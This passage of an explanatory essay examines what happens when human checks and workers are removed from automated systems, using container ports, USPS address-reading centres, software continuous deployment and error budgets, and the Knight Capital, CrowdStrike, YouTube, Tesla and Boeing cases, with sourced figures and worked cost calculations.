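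Normal work at an automated terminal also stops when a container doesn't fit its rules, and resumes only when someone steps in. A conventional port can often confine such an exception to one stage, but McKinsey found that an automated port can't, because its stages depend so closely on each other. More than 60% of the operators it surveyed said that ports with many exceptions had probably gone wrong by automating their old manual procedures without simplifying them first. General Motors made a similar mistake at Hamtramck, though the mistake is more excusable at ports because they don't choose what the ships bring.

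### Did experience close the gap?

Most of the evidence up to 2024 suggests that automation didn't make ports more productive. According to the shipping magazine HANSA, *Container Port Automation* (2021), a report by the OECD's International Transport Forum, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of the world's capacity, and found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A port's size, location and organisation mattered more. Automation lowered the total cost of handling a container in some places but not in others, depending largely on local wages.

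PortNews' *Automation?* reports that the research centre CENIT came to a similar view of fully automated terminals in a study commissioned by two dockworkers' organisations. One was the International Transport Workers' Federation (a union body separate from the Forum, though both use the initials ITF). Unions have an interest in hearing that automation doesn't work, but the study agrees with the ministers' forum and with a survey that a port operator helped to organise, which makes the finding easier to believe. In another report, which the European research association ECTRI summarises, CENIT also found that the data pointed to lower productivity, but it expected future technology to solve the problem.

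In 2021, Knatz and colleagues, who are academics, asked senior managers at 32 of the world's 62 working automated terminals to score, from 0 to 7, how much each possible benefit had mattered in the decision to automate and how fully it had been achieved. They asked for opinions because terminals guard their performance data. METRANS, a university transport centre in California, released the full study, according to PortEconomics' *Container Terminal Automation*.

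Safety ranked first on both counts, and 19 of the 32 managers gave it the maximum score as a benefit. All but one terminal saved on labour, though American terminals saved less than they had hoped, perhaps because of wage guarantees for displaced workers. But 38% of the managers had overestimated how far the cost per container would fall. On average, the terminals also did worse than expected at handling large ships, running around the clock and meeting the shipping lines' targets. The managers' reports of disappointment are more convincing than their praise because managers who chose to automate have good reason to call it a success.

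GAO's study, which a 2022 law required, drew on 34 interviews with ports, terminal operators, suppliers, unions and others. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment, contrary to their expectations. A few American ports and operators thought it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, when the equipment would be near the end of its useful life. GAO found too little data on the effects of automation to draw broad conclusions.

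Safety is the strongest argument for automation. One terminal operator told GAO that it used to have two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal over the years, and had none in the months after it installed automated yard cranes. The Forum, however, found little robust data showing an overall improvement. Keeping people away from heavy machinery very likely prevents injuries, but nobody seems to know how many. Lashing, one of the main sources of accidents, still needs people on the ship.

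Automation also makes terminals more consistent. Drawing on earlier research, Knatz and colleagues suggest that this is a bigger advantage than speed. A shipping line might prefer a terminal that always takes 19 hours to one that averages 17 but sometimes takes 25.

### China's fast terminals

The terminal that Shanghai was about to open in 2017 now looks much better than one would have predicted from the survey. People's Daily Online's *How Shanghai powers the world's fastest port operations?* (2026) reports that a single crane at Yangshan's fourth phase has handled more than 60 containers an hour at its peak, and that the control system has raised efficiency on the quay by about 30% over traditional operations. The port still employs crane drivers, who work with joysticks in control rooms more than 30 kilometres away, some of them over 100 kilometres away in central Shanghai. It is still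 only exploring the use of robots to release the twist locks that hold containers together.

*【2026打卡中国】中外博主点赞全国产自主自动化码头智慧科技* (大河网, 2026) reports that Qingdao's automated terminal averages 62.62 containers per crane-hour, is 30% more efficient than a traditional terminal and uses 80% less labour. At that speed, the ship in the example would leave in under ten hours. But the article describes a publicity tour for social-media influencers and mentions the figure alongside the terminal's 13 world records, so the figure may well be a record rather than an everyday average. It also counts containers rather than lifts, so a crane that picks up two containers at once adds two to the count.

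A September 2026 report from the same port gives a more ordinary figure. *山东港口青岛港集装箱作业屡创佳绩* (宋, 2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes several large ships being handled at a steady 36 containers per crane-hour over a public holiday, but doesn't specify whether they used the automated berths. Six ships left the automated terminal an average of an hour and a half early. A rate of 36 would put Qingdao level with the good conventional terminals in the executive's comparison.

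The best Chinese terminals have probably closed the gap, though state media reports are poor evidence that they are twice as fast as other terminals. Their conditions also suit automation. Yangshan's fourth phase handled more than eight million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) in 2025, while one of GAO's interviewees said a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million for automation to be a worthwhile investment. The Forum also concluded that automation suits terminals with steady, guaranteed traffic.

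Firms and governments have kept building these terminals despite the mixed results. *China's Automated Ports and the Future of Global Logistics* (2026), an opinion column by Hasan Muhammad, cites a count by China's transport ministry of 30 fully automated container terminals in China. Knatz and colleagues found 18 worldwide as of the end of 2021, though the two counts may use different definitions. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025) estimates that about 7% of container ports worldwide are highly automated.

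If an automated terminal turns out to be slow, its operator can't easily bring drivers back, because the layout is built around the machines and is difficult to change. TraPac expected to improve by adding equipment, and APM Terminals planned to more than double the size of its Rotterdam site by 2026.

### Addresses that machines can't read

The US Postal Service (USPS) removed people from mail sorting more gradually, as machines became able to do their work. In the early 1990s its fast sorting machines couldn't read most handwriting, so it set up remote encoding centres, where clerks looked at pictures of the addresses the machines had failed to read and typed in the correct details. The sorting plant then put a matching barcode on the envelope, and the letter continued by machine. According to a press release from the early 2000s, USPS planned from the beginning to shrink the centres as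 the technology improved.

| | Addresses that machines could read | Remote centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2% of handwritten | 55 at the late-1990s peak |
| 1999 | 53% of handwritten | USPS planned to close nine |
| Early 2000s | Target of 93% for all letters | 30 |
| 2013–14 | Nearly 98% of handwritten, 99.5% of machine-addressed | 1 from 2014 |
| 2024 | About 99% of all addresses | 1 |

The 1990s figures come from Mayer's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999). The 2013 figures come from a New York Times report quoted in Hot Air's *Where mail with illegible addresses goes to be read* (2013). Tech Monitor dates the 2% to 1995 and reports a later rise to 86%. The source for 2024 is USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), which adds that the centres also emptied because people were sending far fewer handwritten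 letters.

The centres once employed about 32,000 clerks, according to The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine. The last one, in Salt Lake City, had about 870 clerks in 2022 and just over 730 employees of all kinds in 2024. In the early 2000s, sorting 1,000 letters cost more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine.

A read rate doesn't measure accuracy. Clerks see only the addresses that the machine rejects, so if it misreads a 7 as a 1 with high confidence, the letter goes to the wrong house without a clerk checking it. A careless designer could therefore raise the read rate, and close more centres, by setting the machine to accept less certain readings. An early version of the handwriting software sorted 45% of handwritten letters with an error rate of 2%.

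The break-even rule sets a sensible limit on when to accept the machine's guess. Suppose that sending an address to a clerk costs five cents more than accepting the machine's answer, that the clerk is always right, and that each misread letter costs the Postal Service $1 to redirect. The Postal Service should then use a clerk whenever the machine has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The $1 doesn't include the trouble caused to someone whose cheque arrives a week late. If the Postal Service counted that too, it would send more addresses to clerks.

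USPS paid attention to errors as well as read rates. Its 1999 contract with Lockheed Martin offered rewards for reading more than 75% of handwritten mail and for making fewer mistakes. The next upgrade aimed to raise the read rate by eight percentage points and cut errors by up to half. If it came close to these targets, USPS needed fewer clerks and sorted mail more accurately. But errors are much harder to count than unread letters. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* explains that testers need images whose correct addresses they already know, and that preparing these is "extremely expensive", so they check only a sample. The 99% that USPS gave for 2024 is the share of addresses its machines could read, not necessarily the share they read correctly.

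The Postal Service had an easier problem than the ports in one important way, because a sorting machine can usually detect when it has failed and then sends only an image, which a clerk handles in about four seconds. USPS could also close its centres one at a time as the number of images fell, whereas port operators have to commit to a layout years before they know how well the machines will work.

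Canada Post sent representatives to study the American system and decided against it. According to the Salt Lake City centre's manager, Barbara Batin, it chose to make customers print their addresses instead. That also removes the need for most of the clerks, by shifting some of the work to the people who post the letters.

The clerks who remain have harder work than their predecessors because the machines now read everything that is merely untidy. "We get the worst of the worst," Batin said in 2013. Managers test the clerks twice a week on speed and accuracy. The clerks have also taken on customs forms and labelling images for AI. In 1999 John Rapp, a USPS vice president, expected more centres to close but thought they might never become obsolete, since there could always be some mail that computers couldn't read. In 2024 computers could read about 99% of addresses, but the last centre was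 still receiving 2.3 million images a day.

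## Software released without a human gate, from the 2000s to 2024

Unlike port operators, software firms can undo many of their mistakes within minutes. From the 2000s on, more of them relied on this ability and stopped requiring a person to approve each release.

Under the older system, programmers collected months of changes into one release and handed it to a separate team of testers, who sent faults back. At many large firms the release then had to pass a second approval gate, a committee called the change advisory board, which decided whether and when it could go live. Gene Kim, a researcher who worked on early surveys of the industry, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releases often involved hundreds of error-prone manual steps and still caused so much disruption that firms dared to make them only once a year. By 2015 Amazon was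 making 136,000 releases a day, or more than one a second, which is too many for a committee to meet about each one.

Amazon's pace requires **continuous deployment**, in which every change that passes automated tests goes live without anyone approving the release. A colleague may still read the code before it joins the main program. This separate gate came under pressure when AI began to write much of the code.

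### One change, step by step

Suppose an online shop with a million customers wants to change how its checkout page calculates delivery charges.

1. A programmer writes the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that others can check before it is merged.
2. Software builds the new version and runs automated tests on it, for example to see whether a parcel to Norway still gets the right charge. If a test fails, the change goes no further.
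3. The new version goes to 1% of customers, or 10,000 people. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.
4. Monitoring software compares failed payments, delays and crashes among those customers with the figures for everyone else.
5. If nothing looks wrong after a waiting period, the shop extends the new version to 10% of customers and then to all of them, with another wait at each stage.
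6. If something does look wrong, the system switches customers back to the old version (a "rollback") and alerts an engineer.

People still write the tests and choose what to monitor, and they can halt a release, but ordinary changes go out without their approval.

This arrangement catches only what somebody thought to test or measure. If the new page undercharges every customer by 50 cents, payments still go through and the graphs look normal. A small first stage can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of affecting anyone in a group of 10,000.

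### Google's error budget

Google wrote down how many failures it would accept in exchange for faster releases. Each service has a reliability target, and the gap between that target and 100% is its **error budget**. A target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016, *Site Reliability Engineering*). Google usually counts failed requests instead, because its services are rarely down everywhere at once. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with the same target, which may fail 1,000 of the million requests it receives in four weeks.

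The team can keep releasing while some budget remains. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers with plenty left can take more risks, such as skimping on testing or releasing more often. Once the budget is gone, Thurgood's policy halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. The policy also requires a written investigation of any incident that uses more than a fifth of the four-week budget, or about eight minutes of total failure.

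Staged release makes the budget last much longer. Suppose a faulty change completely breaks the service for everyone who receives it, and the team reverses it after half an hour.

| Users who receive the change | Budget used | Share of the monthly 43.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 minutes | 69% |
| 10% | 3 minutes | 7% |
| 1% | 0.3 minutes | 0.7% |

A team that releases to everyone at once can make this mistake once a month and still meet its target, while a team that starts with 1% of users can make it 144 times. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends gradual releases to conserve the error budget, and says developers and reliability engineers share the aim of using that budget to release new features as fast as possible.

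Like the Bell System's acceptable quality level, Google's reliability target is a written tolerance for faults, but Google also treats it as a ceiling on quality. It wants a service to beat its target, "but not by much", because extra reliability costs money and slows down new features. It also argues that people whose phones are 99% reliable can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its business products because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more.

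Google also shows how to calculate what an improvement is worth. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in $900, so the firm should spend no more than that on it. The calculation counts only the firm's own revenue, so it leaves out external costs, such as the orders a shop may lose when it can't reach its email during an outage. Google bears some of these losses through penalties in its contracts with business customers, but people who use a free service have no such contract.

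The budget only works if reliability engineers have the authority to stop releases. Thurgood's policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a freeze addresses the main cause. But a freeze can create the same problem as the old yearly release. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing code in the meantime, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends.

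An error budget also treats one failed request much like another, even though some failures are far worse. In Google's own example, engineers can fix a contacts program while it runs if it sometimes fails to show profile pictures, but Google thinks it would be right to take the whole service down if the program showed one user's private contacts to another.

### Do faster teams break more?

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who work in software and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. *DORA 2025 faster but are we any better (2025)* describes the industry's surprise at an early finding that the best teams could release hundreds of times a day and had lower failure rates than their peers. Earlier DORA research also found that teams needing approval from a manager or change board outside the team released more slowly, with no fewer failed changes.

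For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people between 13 June and 21 July and also collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It asked respondents how often they released software, roughly what percentage of changes degraded the service and needed repair, and how long recovery took.

| DORA's 2025 survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Release several times a day, on demand | 16% |
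| Release less than once a month | 24% |
| At most 8% of changes fail | 36% |
| More than 16% of changes fail | 38% |
| Recover from a failed change in under an hour | 21% |
| Need a day or more to recover | 43% |

DORA then sorted the answers statistically into seven types of team. Two of these types, which together made up 40% of respondents, did well on both speed and stability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off is a "myth".

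That claim is too strong, because the answers are estimates by the people who do the work, and skilled teams may be both faster and more reliable for reasons unrelated to removing a gate. MIT's comparison of car plants had the same weakness. Another 15% of DORA's respondents belonged to teams that were stable and rather slow, so slowness didn't make their software worse. Google's error budget is also based on a trade-off, since a team that tests less should expect to use up its budget sooner. The two ideas are compatible, because a team with good tests can be both faster and more reliable than one without them, and either team may still cause more failures if it hurries.

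AI seems to have produced such a trade-off. In 2024 DORA found that greater use of AI was associated with slower delivery and less stability. In 2025 it found faster delivery, but still less stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that this was no surprise because there is always pressure to move faster, "and then stability kind of comes second." CircleCI, which sells testing tools, likewise reports in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify responded to the extra volume by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back.

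The recovery times matter most for the argument about removing gates. Only about a fifth of respondents could recover within an hour, so a firm that plans to drop its gate because software is easy to undo should first check whether it can quickly undo its own releases.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

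Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July it copied new code in stages to the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still held code for a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the Power Peg code.

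When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending trades for them without limit. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, and in 37 of those its trades helped move the price by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

The SEC found that no second technician had reviewed the copying and that Knight had no written rule requiring a review. It concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the disaster. If such a check costs $100 of an engineer's time, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss of this size in 4.6 million releases. There is no sign that Knight ever had this check, so the case shows what a human check can be worth but is little evidence of what happens when a firm removes one.

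Knight also lacked several automatic defences. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or stop trading when Knight exceeded them. Staff also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

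Staged release and rollback, the two techniques meant to replace a human gate, both failed at Knight. The firm released the new code in stages, but the trading programme that used it didn't start until 1 August, so Knight couldn't see the new function in use during the earlier stages. When Knight then tried a rollback, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and these started running Power Peg too.

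Knight's owners bore most of the loss. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with its rival Getco. The SEC settlement required Knight to pay an outside consultant to review how it released software.

### Microsoft's testers and the missing files

In July 2014 Microsoft announced up to 18,000 job cuts. Most were connected with the Nokia phone business it had just bought, but the cuts also included dedicated Windows testers. Developers took over more testing of their own code. Microsoft also relied on data from users' computers and on volunteers, called Windows Insiders, who ran early versions and reported problems.

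On 2 October 2018, Microsoft began to release a large update to Windows 10, but withdrew it within days because some users had lost files. If a user had moved a standard folder, such as Documents, to a new location but still had files in the old one, the update deleted the old folder and everything in it. Microsoft said that one in 10,000 installations had led to reports of actual data loss, and it released a corrected version in November.

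The job cuts four years earlier may not explain why the fault was missed. Microsoft had since changed much else about how it built Windows, and dedicated testers might also have missed a fault that needed such an unusual set-up. The more specific failure was in how Microsoft handled warnings. Some volunteers had reported missing files before the release, but their reports didn't stop it. Microsoft afterwards added a way for volunteers to mark how severe a problem was. Ranking faults by the number of complaints would have placed this one low, but a person who understood one of the reports would probably have held the update.

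The staged release limited the damage because Microsoft withdrew the update before most computers had installed it. But withdrawing it didn't restore the files that users had already lost.

### CrowdStrike's 21st field

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed more than 8.5 million computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare.

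CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon and a file sent to it. CrowdStrike tests new versions of Falcon extensively, but it also sends out frequent small files that describe new kinds of attack. One type of description had 21 fields, while Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every earlier description had a "wildcard" in the last field, which matches anything, so Falcon didn't need to read a value. The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

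CrowdStrike had tested this feature both manually and automatically, but all 12 automated test cases used the wildcard. The program that checked each new file was written as if Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved this one. Falcon had no safeguard against reading past the end of its list. CrowdStrike then sent the file out without a staged release.

A human reviewer who looked only at the new file would have seen nothing wrong with it. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have needed to know about a mismatch elsewhere that CrowdStrike's own tests had missed. Staged release would almost certainly have limited the outage, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file. The root-cause report doesn't describe a human check that CrowdStrike had cut, so the outage is a poor argument against removing approval gates, but it is a good reason to put another safeguard in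 place when removing them.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair many machines by hand. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the machines back online. CrowdStrike's customers, and their passengers and patients, bore much of the loss. The company has since begun releasing updates in stages, with a wait at each stage, and has brought in two outside firms to review its code. It also lets customers decide when to accept new files, so they can now add their own gate before an update is installed.

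### YouTube without moderators

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and human reviewers then decide on most of them, clearing millions every quarter. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in 2020, YouTube had to choose between leaving more harmful videos up and letting the software remove more videos on its own. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose more automatic removal, knowing that the software would also take down videos that broke no rules. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube "accepted a lower level of accuracy", and removals in those two areas more than tripled.

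The trade publication Tubefilter (2020) reported the figures for the first two quarters of the year. The last two rows follow from them.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

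Removals nearly doubled, but successful appeals almost quadrupled, so accuracy clearly fell. It is harder to tell by how much, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true share of wrongful removals is therefore probably between 1.4% and 50%, a range too wide to show how far accuracy fell. If the software removed even a fair part of the millions of videos that reviewers would normally have cleared, most of the wrongly removed videos stayed down.

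The creators of those videos bore the loss. YouTube softened it by not issuing "strikes", its formal penalties, for most videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, so human review came after removal instead of before it.

By September YouTube was bringing moderators back. Tubefilter reported that Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said machines couldn't be as precise as people, and that reviewers were especially important for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube now states that in most cases its software only flags a video for a trained reviewer, and that a person handles any appeal. The pandemic had forced YouTube to rely less on moderators, so their return doesn't prove that a firm would reverse a cut made to save money. But YouTube had a working system that needed fewer people, and it decided that the loss of accuracy wasn't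 worth it.

### When undoing a mistake is cheap

In a hypothetical case, the online shop described earlier loses $1,000 a minute once a faulty change reaches all its customers. One change in 20 is faulty. A reviewer would cost $100 per change, including the cost of delay, and would catch half the faults.

If the shop releases to everyone and needs a day to repair a fault, each fault costs $1.44 million and the review is worth $36,000 per change. If it releases to 1% of customers first and reverses a fault after half an hour, each fault costs $300 and the review is worth $7.50, so the shop should stop paying for it.

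Now suppose that one faulty change in 1,000 also leaks customers' private data, causing $10 million of harm that a rollback can't undo. Preventing those leaks adds $250 to the value of each review, so the gate is worth keeping after all. But if the shop bears only a tenth of that harm and its customers bear the rest, each review is worth only about $33 to the shop, and it will drop the gate.

So the case for a gate depends heavily on rare failures that a firm can't undo, and routine figures on failed changes are least informative about these. Reversing a change doesn't always reverse its effects. Knight could delete code but couldn't undo four million trades, and a reinstated video doesn't regain the audience it would have had that week. Delay can also make a reversible change permanent in practice. In a scenario that Google Cloud describes, engineers spend more than two weeks on a slow rise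 in errors, and by then rolling back all the daily releases made since is impractical.

A firm could keep a human gate only for changes that delete data, move money or reach every machine at once, and let the rest through. But it would have to recognise the dangerous changes in advance, and some look routine. Knight's technician was copying files to eight servers, and CrowdStrike was sending out a type of file it had already sent several times without trouble.

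## Car, aircraft and phone factories from 2016 to 2026

Tesla planned to build its Model 3 with far more automation than its earlier cars. The factory was in NUMMI's old building in Fremont, and the project's code name was "Alien Dreadnought". In 2016 the chief executive, Elon Musk, promised "really, really crazy" efficiency. Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* reports that he told investors in May 2017 that rivals would find the factory very difficult to copy.

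### Tesla's fluff and conveyor belts

The assembly line relied on what Musk called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts". The network didn't work, and Tesla removed all of it. Another machine used cameras and a robot to lay fluffy fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. Musk told investors in May 2018 that it often misplaced the mats or failed to pick them up, and that human hands are much better at handling fluff. Tesla then found that the car didn't need the mats.

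Tesla could build more of its older models, where people did more of the work, by adding hours of labour. Musk explained in November 2017 that this was no longer possible with the Model 3, because a machine that was "limping along" reduced the output of the whole line. Suppose a line has 30 automated stations in a row, with no spare half-built cars between them, and each station works 98% of the time. All 30 work at once only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Even at 99.5% per station, the line loses about a seventh of its output. A worker can correct a small mistake, such as dropping a mat, without waiting for a repair.

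Tesla built only 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017 and 2,425 in the fourth, when it averaged fewer than 200 a week. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla made 2,020 in a week at the end of March 2018, against a target of 2,500, and was still aiming for 5,000 a week by the end of June. In April Musk conceded that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and turned back to human workers. He also blamed the slow production on putting too much new technology into the car at once.

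Tesla reported making 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of June, some of them on an extra assembly line in a tent that relied more on manual work. It couldn't hold that pace at first, and averaged about 4,100 a week over the next three months. Tesla has kept using robots heavily for jobs such as welding, but it is still far from running a factory without people. Its plant near Berlin employed more than 10,000 people in 2025.

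The loss was easy to see because Tesla made fewer cars than planned. It had announced weekly targets, and anyone could compare them with its results every quarter. Tesla also bore most of the loss, since it was paying for a factory that produced few cars to sell, though buyers who had put down deposits had to wait longer. The company therefore didn't need an inspector or regulator to persuade it that something was wrong.

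The analyst Max Warburton called Tesla's plan a "fallacy" a month before Musk's admission. Warburton, who had studied car plants for the MIT research group, told investors that automating final assembly doesn't work and that automation goes with lower quality. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the MIT data from around 1990, in which highly automated plants had fewer defects. But those data covered all direct production steps, including welding and painting, where robots do well. Some of Tesla's trouble was in final assembly, where the parts are more awkward to handle.

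### Boeing's case for fewer inspectors

Boeing's losses were harder to see because it was removing people who checked the work rather than those who did it. In early 2019 the company had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area. Building an airliner involves tens of thousands of jobs, and an inspector typically had to sign off each one. Gates (2019), in *Boeing revamps quality control*, reported that Boeing planned to drop thousands of these checks. It also planned to cut about 450 inspector posts that year and perhaps as many again in 2020, and promised to move the inspectors to other work.

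Boeing's vice president of quality, Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, had come from the car industry and wanted aircraft "built right first time". Mechanics began sliding an electronic ribbon into the gaps where a 787's wing meets its body. The ribbon measured the gap at each of 120 bolts and sent the results straight to the shop that made the shims, the thin pieces that fill the gaps. Mechanics had previously found each shim's size by trial and error and written it in a ledger. Inspectors kept checking every plane until the data showed few defects, then checked only occasionally. Boeing also had a wrench that recorded whether the mechanic had tightened each nut correctly, and it had redesigned some electrical connectors so that nobody could join the wrong ones.

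Gonzalez-Beltran wanted inspectors to check one part in 100 or one in 1,000 where a process was stable. Inspectors would then audit a sample instead of approving every part. An internal document also gave managers the argument that mechanics who verified their own work wouldn't have to wait for an inspector.

Gonzalez-Beltran also argued that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects. This is a weak reason to drop them. If inspectors catch 87 of every 100 faults, 13 get past them. Without inspectors, all 100 would, unless a later check found them. The new tools would have to prevent 87% of faults to keep the number of escapes unchanged. Boeing's chart, which Gates obtained, showed that defects per plane fell by 20% between 2017 and 2018. Some jobs, such as measuring gaps, may have improved much more, and Boeing said those were the ones where it would cut inspections.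 But justifying each cut required knowing the fault rate for that job.

### Fewer defects or fewer records?

The machinists' union, which represented the inspectors, didn't trust Boeing's numbers. Its newspaper accused the company of "essentially masking defects" by pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them, then using the cleaner records to justify dropping inspections. Several inspectors described this pressure at a union meeting. Another, who spoke to Gates separately from the union, said a typical defect had "just stopped being documented."

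Inspectors had jobs to protect, so their word alone might not settle the matter, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, had just confirmed one such case. Inspectors in Everett, north of Seattle, had given final approval to bundles of wiring, and other employees later fixed defects in them with no record of the work. The FAA had also upheld an earlier complaint of the same kind. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases of people not following procedure. The two cases show that the records could make quality look better than it was, though not how much of the 20% improvement was false.

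The union's president, Jon Holden, wanted Boeing to remove inspections only after extensive studies had proved that defects were extremely rare. He complained that Boeing hadn't shown the union any such studies (Gates, *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*).

The same article describes a check that was harder to manipulate. Boeing already had auditors from a separate department who picked a small share of jobs at random and watched mechanics do them. In the last three months of 2018, they watched 1,200 of the 60,000 jobs that involved electrically grounding the aircraft's parts so that lightning can pass through safely. Boeing required 95% of these jobs to be done correctly, but the auditors found that only 93% of the ones they watched were.

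A sample of that size makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. If the sample was representative, about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs were done wrong. The true number may have been higher, since people tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching. Boeing said later checks would catch the faults before delivery.

Inspectors then had to check every job of this kind again until ten planes in a row met the standard. At Boeing's rate of one 777 every six working days, that would take about three months. The rule resembles the Bell System's sampling plans, under which full inspection returned automatically when quality slipped. Boeing said the result proved that its system worked, while the inspectors said it proved that they were needed. Both had a point, but Boeing's argument supports removing inspectors only where an independent audit can bring them back.

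### The regulator objects

The FAA had objected for years before Boeing's plan became public. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) describes a 2016 complaint that Boeing was letting technicians approve certain tests without the proper authority. Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to correct it.

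In November 2017 the FAA sent Gonzalez-Beltran three more letters. In one, the FAA called it "not acceptable" for Boeing to replace physical inspections with "verifications", which used data to show indirectly that work was right. Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise its documents. A year later, Gonzalez-Beltran told Gates that the FAA understood and endorsed the changes.

By the union's count, Boeing had cut the inspections on each 737 MAX from 14,300 in 2017 to about 11,000 in 2019. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) reports that the company agreed in April 2019 to let a union committee review every cut, and to restore any inspection whose removal had harmed quality. Committee members weren't satisfied, and in late 2020 they took ten cases to the FAA.

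The FAA upheld the complaints in May 2021. It found that Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers who lacked the right training, and had no process for justifying the removal of a mandatory inspection. It also ruled that inspectors couldn't approve a test of a working system just by reading the paperwork, because they couldn't know whether the data were accurate unless they watched the test. This ruling affected a central part of Boeing's plan, which relied on mechanics and their tools to report on their own work.

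### What Boeing had restored by 2021

Boeing had restored some, but not all, of the checks by then. The machinists' union, IAM, announced in May 2021 that inspections were coming back on parts of production. Inspectors had resumed checking thousands of precisely drilled holes in autumn 2020, and Boeing was recalling many inspectors it had laid off. Boeing dates the return of the hole checks to 2019–20.

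It is less clear whether Boeing cut the 900 posts. After the 2024 accident, Boeing told Gates that it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles" and had reinstated every check removed under the plan (*Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, 2024). Gates also reports that Boeing never carried out the job cuts. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that Boeing eliminated 900 inspectors. Boeing's version seems more likely, since the Senate document's source is an earlier staff memo that describes only a plan. The layoffs the union mentions may have been due to the pandemic, when about 6,000 of its members left Boeing.

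Boeing took longer to finish putting the checks back. The FAA didn't certify until 2023 that Boeing had corrected the problems it identified in 2021. In 2024 Boeing's new head of quality, Elizabeth Lund, told accident investigators, "We are undoing much of what was done", and added that the company hadn't properly considered all the risks. An anonymous whistleblower told the Senate staff that some processes still had no inspection.

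Nobody has shown how many faults escaped because of the missing checks. In 2020 Boeing began to find out-of-tolerance gaps in the bodies of its 787s, and it delivered almost none of the planes between that autumn and August 2022. Shims are supposed to fill such gaps, and Boeing had stopped most in-person checks of shimming. The cuts are an obvious possible cause of the problem, but not a proven one. The FAA took no action on planes already in service that production workers had inspected.

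### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plane was about three months old. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. The blowout left a hole beside the passenger seats and caused eight minor injuries.

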